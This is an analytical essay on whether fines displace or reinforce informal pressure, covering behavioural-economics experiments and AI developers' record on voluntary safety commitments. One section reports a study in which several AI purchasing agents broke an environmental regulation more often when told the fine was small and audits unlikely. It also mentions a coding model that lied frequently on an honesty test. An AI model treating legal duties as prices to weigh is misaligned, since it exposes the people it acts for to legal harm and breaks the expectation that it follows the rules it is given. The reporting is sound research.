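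Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design with more detailed records. A commenter on the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) says that this follow-up replicated the original but seems never to have got past a rough draft, which is weak support for such a famous finding. Later online surveys found the opposite. People asked what they would do in the day-care situation were less willing to be late when there was a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once it ended. A fine for misreporting income had the same effect. But people may not behave as they say they would, so these surveys don't refute a field study.

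### Who gets the money, and who makes the threat

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to test in isolation the idea that a fine makes people treat a prohibited act as something they can buy. They paid volunteers in advance to do a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money, but a partner had to do extra work. In one version the volunteer owed the partner nothing for failing, in another a small sum, and in a third a sum in proportion to the extra work.

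On average, people kept their contracts equally often in all three versions, because two opposite reactions cancelled out. Volunteers who generally cared about other people's interests became less reliable when they could pay for a breach, while more selfish volunteers became more reliable. Whether a payment option helps or harms can therefore depend on how selfish the people in the group are.

The researchers then sent the payment to the experimenter instead of the partner, and this time the conscientious volunteers became more reliable. They could no longer think of the payment as compensating the person they had let down, so it looked like a punishment. By this logic, a fine paid to the state should do less damage than compensation paid to the injured party, as in a trade dispute.

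The motive behind a penalty matters too. In *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism*, Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003) had one player, the investor, send money to another, the trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. The investor asked for a specific amount back, and the trustee could return any amount. In some games the investor could also threaten to fine the trustee for returning less than requested.

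Trustees returned about 41% of the tripled money when no fine was possible and about 30% when the investor threatened one. They returned the most, about 48%, when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Threats reduced returns the most when the investor demanded an unfair share, and only a little when the demand was reasonable.

Investors chose whether to threaten a penalty, so more generous investors may have received more generous responses. Still, the result is a reason not to treat all penalties alike. A regulator that asks only for what a developer has already promised, and holds its powers in reserve, is in a better position than one whose demands look like an attempt to gain money or control.

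### Why moderate enforcement can do worst

Formal enforcement can also make the audience careless. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) studied this in *More Order with Less Law*, using a two-player contract game. The first player decides whether to offer a contract, and the second decides whether to keep it. If the second player breaks it, a court enforces it with some probability.

Without a contract, each player gets 50 cents. If they make a contract and both honour it, each gets 150. If the second player breaks the contract and the court enforces it, the first player still gets 150 and the second gets 120 after legal costs. If the court doesn't enforce it, the first player gets 20 and the second gets 250.

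| Chance that the court enforces the contract | Average earnings of a second player who breaks it | Average earnings of the first player when that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 237 cents | 33 cents |
| 50% | 185 cents | 85 cents |
| 90% | 133 cents | 137 cents |

At 90%, breaking a contract earns less than keeping it, so even selfish people keep their word. At 10%, breaking one is very profitable. The first player would average only 33 cents from a contract with a cheat but gets 50 by staying out, so she will deal only with people she trusts. A second player recognised as honest earns 150 cents from a contract, while a recognised cheat gets no contract and earns 50.

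With a 50% chance of enforcement, a contract with a cheat is worth 85 cents to the first player, so she no longer needs to care whether the other player is honest. Cheats then get as many contracts as honest people and make more from each one. Bohnet and colleagues assume that a trait spreads when the people who have it do well, so in their model honesty gradually disappears under moderate enforcement and spreads under weak enforcement. With these payoffs, honesty declines when the chance of enforcement is between about 23% and 77%.

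To test this, the researchers ran six sessions with 154 people, who played nine rounds each. The chance of enforcement in the first three rounds was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the session. In the last six rounds it was 10% for everyone. If people respond only to current incentives, their experience in the early rounds should not have affected how they played later.

Past enforcement seemed to affect whether second players kept their contracts. They kept more when their group had spent longer under weak enforcement, and fewer after a period of moderate enforcement. Across the five sessions in which players changed partners every round, the share of contracts they kept rose from 41% in the fourth round to 77% in the ninth. People who were behaving well only to protect future deals should have started cheating in the last round, as players did in a sixth session, where they kept the same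 partner throughout.

The experiment is only a weak test of the model. Nobody spent more than three rounds under moderate enforcement, so the results show what people carried over from those rounds but can't show honesty dying out. The measure of a group's history also rose with every round of weak enforcement, so it may have picked up some ordinary learning. And the model requires that people can pick out honest partners, which the players couldn't do because they were anonymous.

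Weak enforcement also discouraged many people from offering contracts, a loss that is easy to overlook. In the final round, 35 of the 69 first players offered none. Only 26 of the 69 pairs (about 38%) made a contract and kept it. The one session that began with strong enforcement did best at first, because people could trade safely with strangers.

The model's account of the customer is the part useful for AI safety. A hospital that expects to bear the losses if an AI system fails will closely examine how the developer tests it. If a court is fairly likely to award compensation, the hospital may buy the cheapest system and stop asking about testing. A fine paid to the state should not have this effect, because the hospital would still bear its losses.

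### How common displacement is

Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments on incentives and willingness to help others. They found both displacement and reinforcement, but displacement was more common. Displacement often makes an incentive less effective than it would be if people were purely selfish, without making it backfire as the fine in Haifa did.

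In laboratory experiments, penalties raised cooperation by an average of about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. This estimate comes from *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange, 2011), which combined 187 results from experiments in which each person gained by leaving cooperation to others. In many of these experiments, however, the players punished one another, so the average reflects peer pressure as much as fines.

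Ireland's charge of 15 euro cents on plastic shopping bags, introduced in 2002, is a well-known success outside the laboratory. Frank Convery, Simon McDonnell and Susana Ferreira (2007) reported in *The Most Popular Tax in Europe?* that use fell from an estimated 328 bags per person a year to 21. The charge was a price in Cooter's sense, so a small price does not always make conduct more acceptable.

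Two differences from Haifa may explain the result. Irish shops had been giving bags away, so shoppers felt little obligation that the charge could displace. The government also explained the charge in a publicity campaign about litter, which encouraged people to disapprove of the bags. The Haifa centres posted a short notice that said only that some parents had been coming late.

### Lawsuits as a source of information

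None of these experiments includes customers who learn about a company's conduct and take their business elsewhere. Two theoretical models do, and in both a penalty can strengthen reputation.

In *Reputation and Litigation*, Baker and Choi (2013) model a company that sells to a long series of customers who each buy once. Customers can't see how careful the company was, and they hear about earlier bad products only if somebody sues. The company can promise to pay damages for a bad product. This promise deters carelessness directly and also gives disappointed customers a reason to sue. Future customers can then learn what happened from the lawsuit and stop buying for a while.

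How much they learn depends on which questions the court decides. Suppose a careful company makes a bad product 10% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time, and every disappointed customer sues. If the court awards damages for any bad product, a careless company is nine times as likely to lose a case as a careful one. If the court also asks whether the company was at fault, and gets this right 80% of the time, a careful company loses a case over 2% of its sales and a careless one over 72%. The careless company is now 36 times as likely to lose, so losing a case is much stronger evidence that a company was careless.

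If a court judged fault at random, the ratio would return to nine, and customers would learn only that the product was bad. This is a problem for AI safety because courts will have little experience deciding what a careful developer would have done.

In this model, damages can also replace some of the reputational penalty. Suppose being careful costs 8 more per sale. With the same 10% and 90% probabilities, damages of 10 would be enough on their own to deter carelessness, because a careless company would expect to pay 9 per sale, compared with 1 for a careful company. Damages of 6 would cover only 4.8 of the 8, so the threat of losing customers would have to make up the other 3.2. Without damages, that threat would have to cover all 8, which would require a longer boycott.

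This displacement does no harm, because the two penalties together are still enough. It may even be an improvement, because a boycott sometimes hits a company that was careful but unlucky, and customers lose a product they wanted.

A small penalty can therefore increase informal losses in Baker and Choi's model if it is just large enough to make suing worthwhile. Without damages, customers would not sue, and there would be no finding to inform everyone else. But customers would learn just as much without a fine if a public agency paid to investigate and published its conclusion. A large penalty may reduce the need for a boycott. Baker and Choi also consider secret settlements, which compensate the victim but keep the information from everyone else.

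### What an offence reveals about the offender

Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, asks what customers can infer from a breach when they know how large the penalty was. He assumes that they avoid an offender because they expect it to behave badly again, not because they want to punish it.

Suppose complying with a rule costs a careful company 10 and a careless one 20. A company later earns profits of 10 if customers believe it is careful, 2 if they believe it is careless, and 6 if they can't tell. If the expected fine is 1, no company complies, because even a careful one would spend 10 to gain at most 8 in future profits and save 1 in fines. Customers then learn nothing from a breach, because every company commits one.

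With an expected fine of 7, careful companies comply and careless ones don't, so customers can tell them apart, and a company that breaks the rule loses 8 in future profits. With an expected fine of 18, careless companies comply too. Customers can no longer tell who is careful, so a company that broke the rule would lose only 4, the difference in future profits between an unknown reputation and a bad one.

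The informal loss therefore rises at first as the fine increases, then falls. A heavy fine makes each breach more damning, but it also leads careless companies to comply, which makes compliance less impressive. In this example, the total loss from a breach still rises, from at most 5 to 15 and then 22.

The pattern changes if there are many kinds of company and their compliance costs follow a bell curve. The few companies that comply when the fine is tiny look exceptionally careful, and the few that still break the rule when it is heavy look exceptionally careless. The informal loss is smallest when the fine is moderate. If half the companies comply, the average compliance costs of compliers and offenders are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and if all but about 2% comply, the gap is 2.4.

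Applying this to AI would require knowing how compliance costs vary among a handful of large developers, which nobody knows. The model is more useful for ruling out the simple rule that a bigger fine always means more disgrace than for predicting the effect of a particular fine.

The advice on detection is firmer. Suppose half of all companies are careful and comply, the other half breach, and customers hear of a breach only when the authorities punish it. If the authorities catch 10% of offenders, a company with a clean record has a 53% chance of being careful, barely above the 50% for companies overall. If they catch 80%, the chance is 83%. A fine of $8 million with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected value as a fine of $1 million with an 80% chance, but only the second gives customers much reason to favor a company with a clean record.

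A public finding can damage a company's reputation even without a fine if outsiders hadn't known about the breach. If they already knew, it adds little. Iacobucci expects a court declaration, which establishes what happened but requires no payment, to damage a company's reputation more than a plea in which the company pays without admitting the offence. By that reasoning, a regulator that settles without an admission could collect money but tell the public very little about what happened.

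The available evidence on real fines is inconclusive. In their work on financial regulation, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found little connection between the size of a fine and the damage to the company's reputation. Iacobucci replies that his model concerns the fine a company expected when it broke the rule, which may be quite different from the one it received. His reply is fair, but it makes the model hard to test.

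Other studies he cites find large informal losses when a company cheats its customers or investors, and much smaller losses when it harms outsiders. A buyer has more reason to avoid a seller who lied to buyers than one who polluted a river. An AI accident that harms outsiders may likewise drive away few of a developer's customers, and a fine might then have little reputational penalty to displace or reinforce.

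### How AI agents respond to a small fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether AI models treat a fine as a price. Twelve models each played an office purchasing assistant and had to recommend a printer toner supplier. Prices started at $2,800 among the three ordinary suppliers and at $5,200 among the two with an environmental certificate. The instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000.

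The researchers varied how they described the regulation and its enforcement. The strictest version required a certified supplier. Some versions mentioned no penalty, while others specified a $2,400 fine with an audit "unlikely but possible", or larger fines with more likely audits. The researchers ran each version 25 times per model.

With a strict rule and no mention of a penalty, ten models chose a certified supplier every time, and the other two did so 96% and 83% of the time. With the small fine added, seven of the twelve complied less often. Average compliance fell from 98% to 84%, mostly because of three models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, its Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%, and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash from 83% to 62%. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit was likely.

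Weak enforcement caused larger drops when the instructions only stated that a regulation existed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fell from 93% to 40%, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 60% to 8%.

Okamoto and colleagues see this as the day-care effect in machines. But the versions with a small fine also stated that an audit was unlikely. The models may have complied less because this suggested that the rule was barely enforced, so the result would fit the information explanation of the Haifa study at least as well as the price explanation. The price explanation does predict the drop in Gemini's compliance from 64% to 28% when a medium fine was called a "charge", but not the 60% compliance when it was called a "surcharge". With only 25 trials per version, these differences are imprecise.

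News of actual enforcement, by contrast, raised compliance sharply. When the request mentioned that another office had just paid a $4,800 fine for the same thing, Grok's compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%.

Social pressure also raised compliance. With no fine, the models complied 69% of the time on average when they read only that the regulation existed. This rose to 94% when they read that local community groups were criticising companies over their suppliers, 92% when they read about coverage in the local press, and 80% when they read that competitors had adopted the standard. Under weak enforcement, reading about the community groups raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 68%.

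The paper is inconsistent about whether these notes accompanied the regulation or replaced it, so its result could mean either that social pressure reinforced a legal rule or that the notes worked better than the rule did.

These results describe the choices of AI models and do not show how the companies that build them respond to fines. The models had no reputation or money at stake, and they had learned from human writing in which people weigh fines against savings. The results do suggest that businesses using AI agents should be careful about telling them that the fine for breaching a legal duty is small.

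### Conditions for displacement and reinforcement

The evidence is strongest for individuals with little at stake. The company models are mostly untested, and no experiment here measures whether customers forgive a company because it has paid a fine. The predictions below therefore say only whether informal losses are likely to rise or fall if nothing else changes. Informal losses here include a person's own guilt or fear of unstated consequences.

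| Condition | Likely effect on informal losses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A small, fixed fine replaces a vague threat of something worse | Displacement | Gneezy and Rustichini |
| The payment goes to the injured party and looks like compensation | Displacement among conscientious people | Kornhauser and colleagues |
| The payment goes to a third party and looks like punishment | Reinforcement among conscientious people | Kornhauser and colleagues |
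| Courts compensate victims often enough to make them careless, but too seldom to deter breaches | Displacement | Bohnet and colleagues |
| A fine separates careful companies from careless ones | Reinforcement | Iacobucci |
| A fine is so large that nearly everyone complies | Either, depending on how compliance costs vary | Iacobucci |
| A public finding reveals a hidden breach, with or without a fine | Reinforcement | Baker and Choi; Iacobucci |

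## Have AI developers kept promises that carried no penalty?

To judge whether fines would displace or reinforce informal pressure on AI developers, we need to know how strong that pressure was without fines. The best evidence comes from July 2023 to the end of 2025, when the leading developers had made public promises to governments but no American or European regulator was yet enforcing an AI safety law against them.

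### The White House promises

Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately judged every company on each of 30 indicators. They agreed on 76% of these 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

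| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Have experts attack models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
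| Protect model weights | 23% |

The labelling score is inflated because companies that make no sound or images got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still the best score in the table.

The score for protecting model weights is less certain because Wang and colleagues give two figures for it, one of them 17%. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in their text and full marks in their table of scores. At least ten companies scored zero in both versions. But a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret, and the companies had not promised to publish them.

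The results on public reporting are harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting the results of safety evaluations.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. King and Lenox found the reverse in the chemical industry, where dirtier companies were more likely to join the voluntary programme. The Forum has published technical guidance that may have helped its members. But four of the six founded it the same month they signed the commitments, and they were already among the companies with the largest safety teams and the most public attention. Some of the promises also made little sense for the others, such as companies that mostly use models built by someone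 else.

The scoring was generous to Meta on protecting children. It got the point because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. More fundamentally, the study measures what companies did, and many might have done the same without promising anything. A developer that was already attacking its own models to find flaws in 2022 would have scored just as well as one that started because of its promise to the White House.

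### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because companies promised a particular document by a particular date. The law firm Freshfields explained at the time that companies had to release their risk thresholds before the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly met every part of the commitment by then. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

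The deadline still seems to have had some effect. At least twelve companies had published or announced a safety framework by late 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of these announcements came that year.

By then 20 organisations had signed. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists frameworks from 12 of them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six others had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour the commitment.

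The Seoul text has no procedure for removing a company that misses the deadline, and the companies that missed it have had little reason to catch up. More than a year after the deadline, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The institute was also still urging Mistral to publish a full framework.

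Developers also promised to follow the frameworks they published, but outsiders can seldom check whether they do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. The wording was often too vague for the researchers to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had followed its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that customers, governments and rival developers have the same difficulty, and proposes paying outside reviewers to check compliance. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

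### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, called it better than rival models on industry tests, and published no safety report with it. Within days, it opened the model to all free users. Google had promised the White House that it would report on each major new model, including its safety evaluations. At the Seoul summit, it had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in its testing.

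Google's first response came before most of the criticism. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release and that Google would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, when it launched the finished product.

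Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. TIME reported that the card had only a brief section on safety. An expert on AI governance quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

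Google had already said that a card was coming, so its existence can't be credited to the press. Criticism may have led Google to publish the longer version of 28 April, though Google never said so. A fuller technical report followed in late June, but Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had already announced that it would come once the 2.5 series was generally available.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published its open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, and the group's website now lists 63. The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises and demanded that it treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state which governments and outside groups test each model, and when.

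Google denied breaking its promises. "We're fulfilling our public commitments," a spokesperson told TIME. But the company then answered a question it had avoided in April, saying it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and to outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received it only after the public release. This disclosure is the clearest change that followed the pressure. The replies printed in TIME and in Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, did not include a timetable or a new definition of deployment.

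*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that Google's late report violated only the spirit of its promise to assess a model before deploying it. It considers Google's refusal to say whether governments had been involved the explicit violation. That reading of the late report is fair, since Google maintained that it had run its tests before the release, and the passage on assessment sets no deadline for publishing the results.

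Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published a detailed safety report in November 2025, the same month it released the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests by outside groups without naming them, but in December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among them. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) was also more informative than earlier cards.

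The letter may have contributed to this, but the law may have too. California had passed SB 53 in September, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August. Google had also revised its safety framework in September. Google has published nothing that shows which of these contributed.

The improvement did not last. In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, and its score on a difficult reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new risk assessment when a model gains meaningful new abilities. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on The Midas Project's monitoring, a spokesperson first pointed to the older model's evaluations, then said that Google had done additional ones. A week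 after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the public had been using a new, unannounced model for seven days.

### xAI and its competitors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. It then set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report.

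Staff at competing companies criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even China's DeepSeek usually published such reports, according to Futurism. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

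About five weeks later, on 20 August, xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). The document had been due in February, and xAI had promised it for May, so the criticism could at most have shortened the delay.

In the framework, xAI set an unusually precise limit by committing not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She responds that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models because they often act on their own. xAI released the model even though its framework, unlike most, made the breach easy to see.

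xAI revised the document again on 30 December, two days before California's law took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with that law. The timing of this revision is much easier to explain by the law than by anything competitors had posted in July.

Marks and Barak were also speaking as individuals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have withheld anything from xAI because of Grok 4, and they may have had little to withhold. When Wang and colleagues listed the members of the Frontier Model Forum, xAI was not one of them, so the members could not threaten to expel it. By contrast, the nuclear industry's institute could put pressure on the worst operator in the country because every operator was a member.

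The other developers were not well placed to complain either. OpenAI had published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that carries out long web searches, 22 days after releasing it, the same delay as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's report on Llama 4 had as little detail as Google's first model card. Downs and Jones argued that governments prefer mild penalties because they expect to break some rules themselves, and AI developers have the same reason to be lenient with each other.

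### Scorecards

Watchdogs grade companies to make breaches easier to compare. For the 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators, and had seven outside experts grade it.

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
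| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

If bad grades shamed companies into doing better, grades should tend to rise. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, only Meta improved, and four got worse. The comparison is rough, because the institute added two indicators on harm and military use, and the experts may have become stricter as models became more dangerous. Still, it gives no evidence that companies with low grades were trying to improve.

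Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now answered it, when almost none were interested at first. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and answering a questionnaire takes much less effort than delaying a model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, however, found companies less willing to engage with its 2025 edition than before. Anthropic, which tops the institute's list, was among the companies for which the Stanford team had to gather the information itself.

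Grades also reflect the graders' priorities. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls. Axios noted that the panel included several prominent people who are deeply worried about advanced AI. A customer who does not share their worries can reasonably ignore the grades, in which case a low grade does not hurt the company.

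A watchdog seems to be more effective when it exposes a particular fact. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after the press revealed that the policy severely restricted what departing staff could say about the company. In this case, as when Google named its testers, outsiders asked for something specific that the company could provide in a day without slowing its research.

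### Staff, customers and investors

Employees are hard to replace, so they can hurt a developer by leaving. They also know more than any watchdog and can tell everyone else what they saw. So far, speaking out seems to matter more than leaving.

The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN (2026) reported that he did not say why he was leaving and made only vague references to the company. Anthropic thanked him and noted that he had not been its head of safety. Outsiders could learn little from his departure about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Two co-founders of xAI resigned the same week, leaving half of the original group. xAI was merging with Musk's SpaceX at the time, which could explain their resignations just as well as a broken promise could.

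Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September was much more informative. He warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and two current employees publicly backed some of what he said. One was Marks, who had criticised xAI the year before. The other was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Staff who can say such things and keep their jobs are a useful source of information about their employer. But none of the three accused Anthropic of breaking a specific commitment, and nobody has shown that the company found it harder to hire afterwards.

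In the best-documented case of a developer losing a customer, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it kept to its limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Other customers may have trusted Anthropic more as a result, but that is harder to observe than a cancelled contract. In this case a large customer was rewarding developers for relaxing their rules. Before 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all prohibited military uses of their models, and by 2026 all four were seeking defence work.

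Investors may push in the same direction. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies will discard safety commitments once these become inconvenient. Training a leading model requires billions of dollars, and Hermle and Leicht expect the suppliers of money and chips to reject commitments that reduce returns. In the basic rule, *R* would then be negative for this part of the audience, because breaking an expensive promise would please them. Hermle and Leicht base this prediction on incentives and do not show that any investor has demanded that a company drop a commitment. They also overlook investors who fear that a serious accident would destroy their investment.

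### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most demanding promise in any safety framework is to stop. Anthropic made the strongest version of this promise in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause if a model reached a specified level of danger and the company had not put specified protections in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4.

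Gallagher reports two reasons given by people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

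Karnofsky's argument matters because it applies to any heavy penalty that depends on the company's own measurements. Suppose a developer must either report a dangerous ability and pause for a year, or find a reason to doubt the test. The longer the pause, the greater the temptation to doubt the test. Removing the pause would remove that temptation, but also the protection the test was meant to trigger. Having outsiders run the test would reduce the temptation and keep the protection, though it would not help with Kaplan's problem of competitors who do not pause.

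Anthropic has suffered little visible harm from changing its promise. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute gave it a C+, the same grade as before and again the highest of any company, though its reviewers criticised the retreat and asked Anthropic to reverse it. Gallagher mentions reports that the company's yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion soon after the change. These measures are crude, because some customers or recruits may have turned away without saying so, and Anthropic might have earned a B if it had kept the old promise.

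One explanation, based on Guzman's theory of reputation, is that few observers had expected the promise to hold. Anthropic also changed the promise publicly and gave reasons, instead of quietly breaking it. People who would punish a company for ignoring its own policy may be more forgiving if it rewrites the policy first, which is a weakness of any promise that its maker can revise at will.

Customers also could not easily switch to a developer with a stronger promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, and some companies now make restraint depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers complained about shifting standards.

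OpenAI has also disputed the meaning of a promise without rewriting it. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, but the company admitted deep in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet that standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI said it had no robust test for that ability. Two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the wording. Nobody had the authority to settle the argument before the release.

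Voluntary commitments remain important despite such gaps. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments the weakest design. He includes them because they are the rules in use for the most capable systems.

### Calls to slow down

Making restraint conditional on competitors is sensible if it persuades them to join in. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that each of these statements was conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first or specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

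Such conditions are hard to satisfy even when companies mean well. Suppose nine developers each agree to pause only if all the others do, and each is 90% likely to go along when the time comes. If their decisions are independent, the chance that the other eight all go along is only 43% for any one developer, so it would probably not have to pause. If each is 80% likely, the chance falls to 17%.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was an unusually large act of peer pressure across competing companies, but the signatories did not threaten to resign or stop work. Their appeal to the government suggests that they did not expect their employers to slow down on their own.

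Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. The leaders of three competing developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk, publicly supported the call. But endorsing a slowdown for everyone can improve a company's reputation without obliging it to do anything until the others agree.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Unlike the earlier statements, these measures did not depend on what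 anyone else did.

Anthropic's six-week training delay will probably have little effect on the race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and competitors can keep training. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of how AI will develop. It covers only the postponed training run, so it doesn't account for any safety progress Anthropic makes with the extra time or the possibility that competitors might also delay training.

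No competitor appeared to have matched the delay by 5 December, but five days is too short a time to expect a response. OpenAI had paused some of its own training in August and September, before Anthropic's announcement, so those pauses can't have been a response to it. The second pause followed a security failure inside OpenAI.

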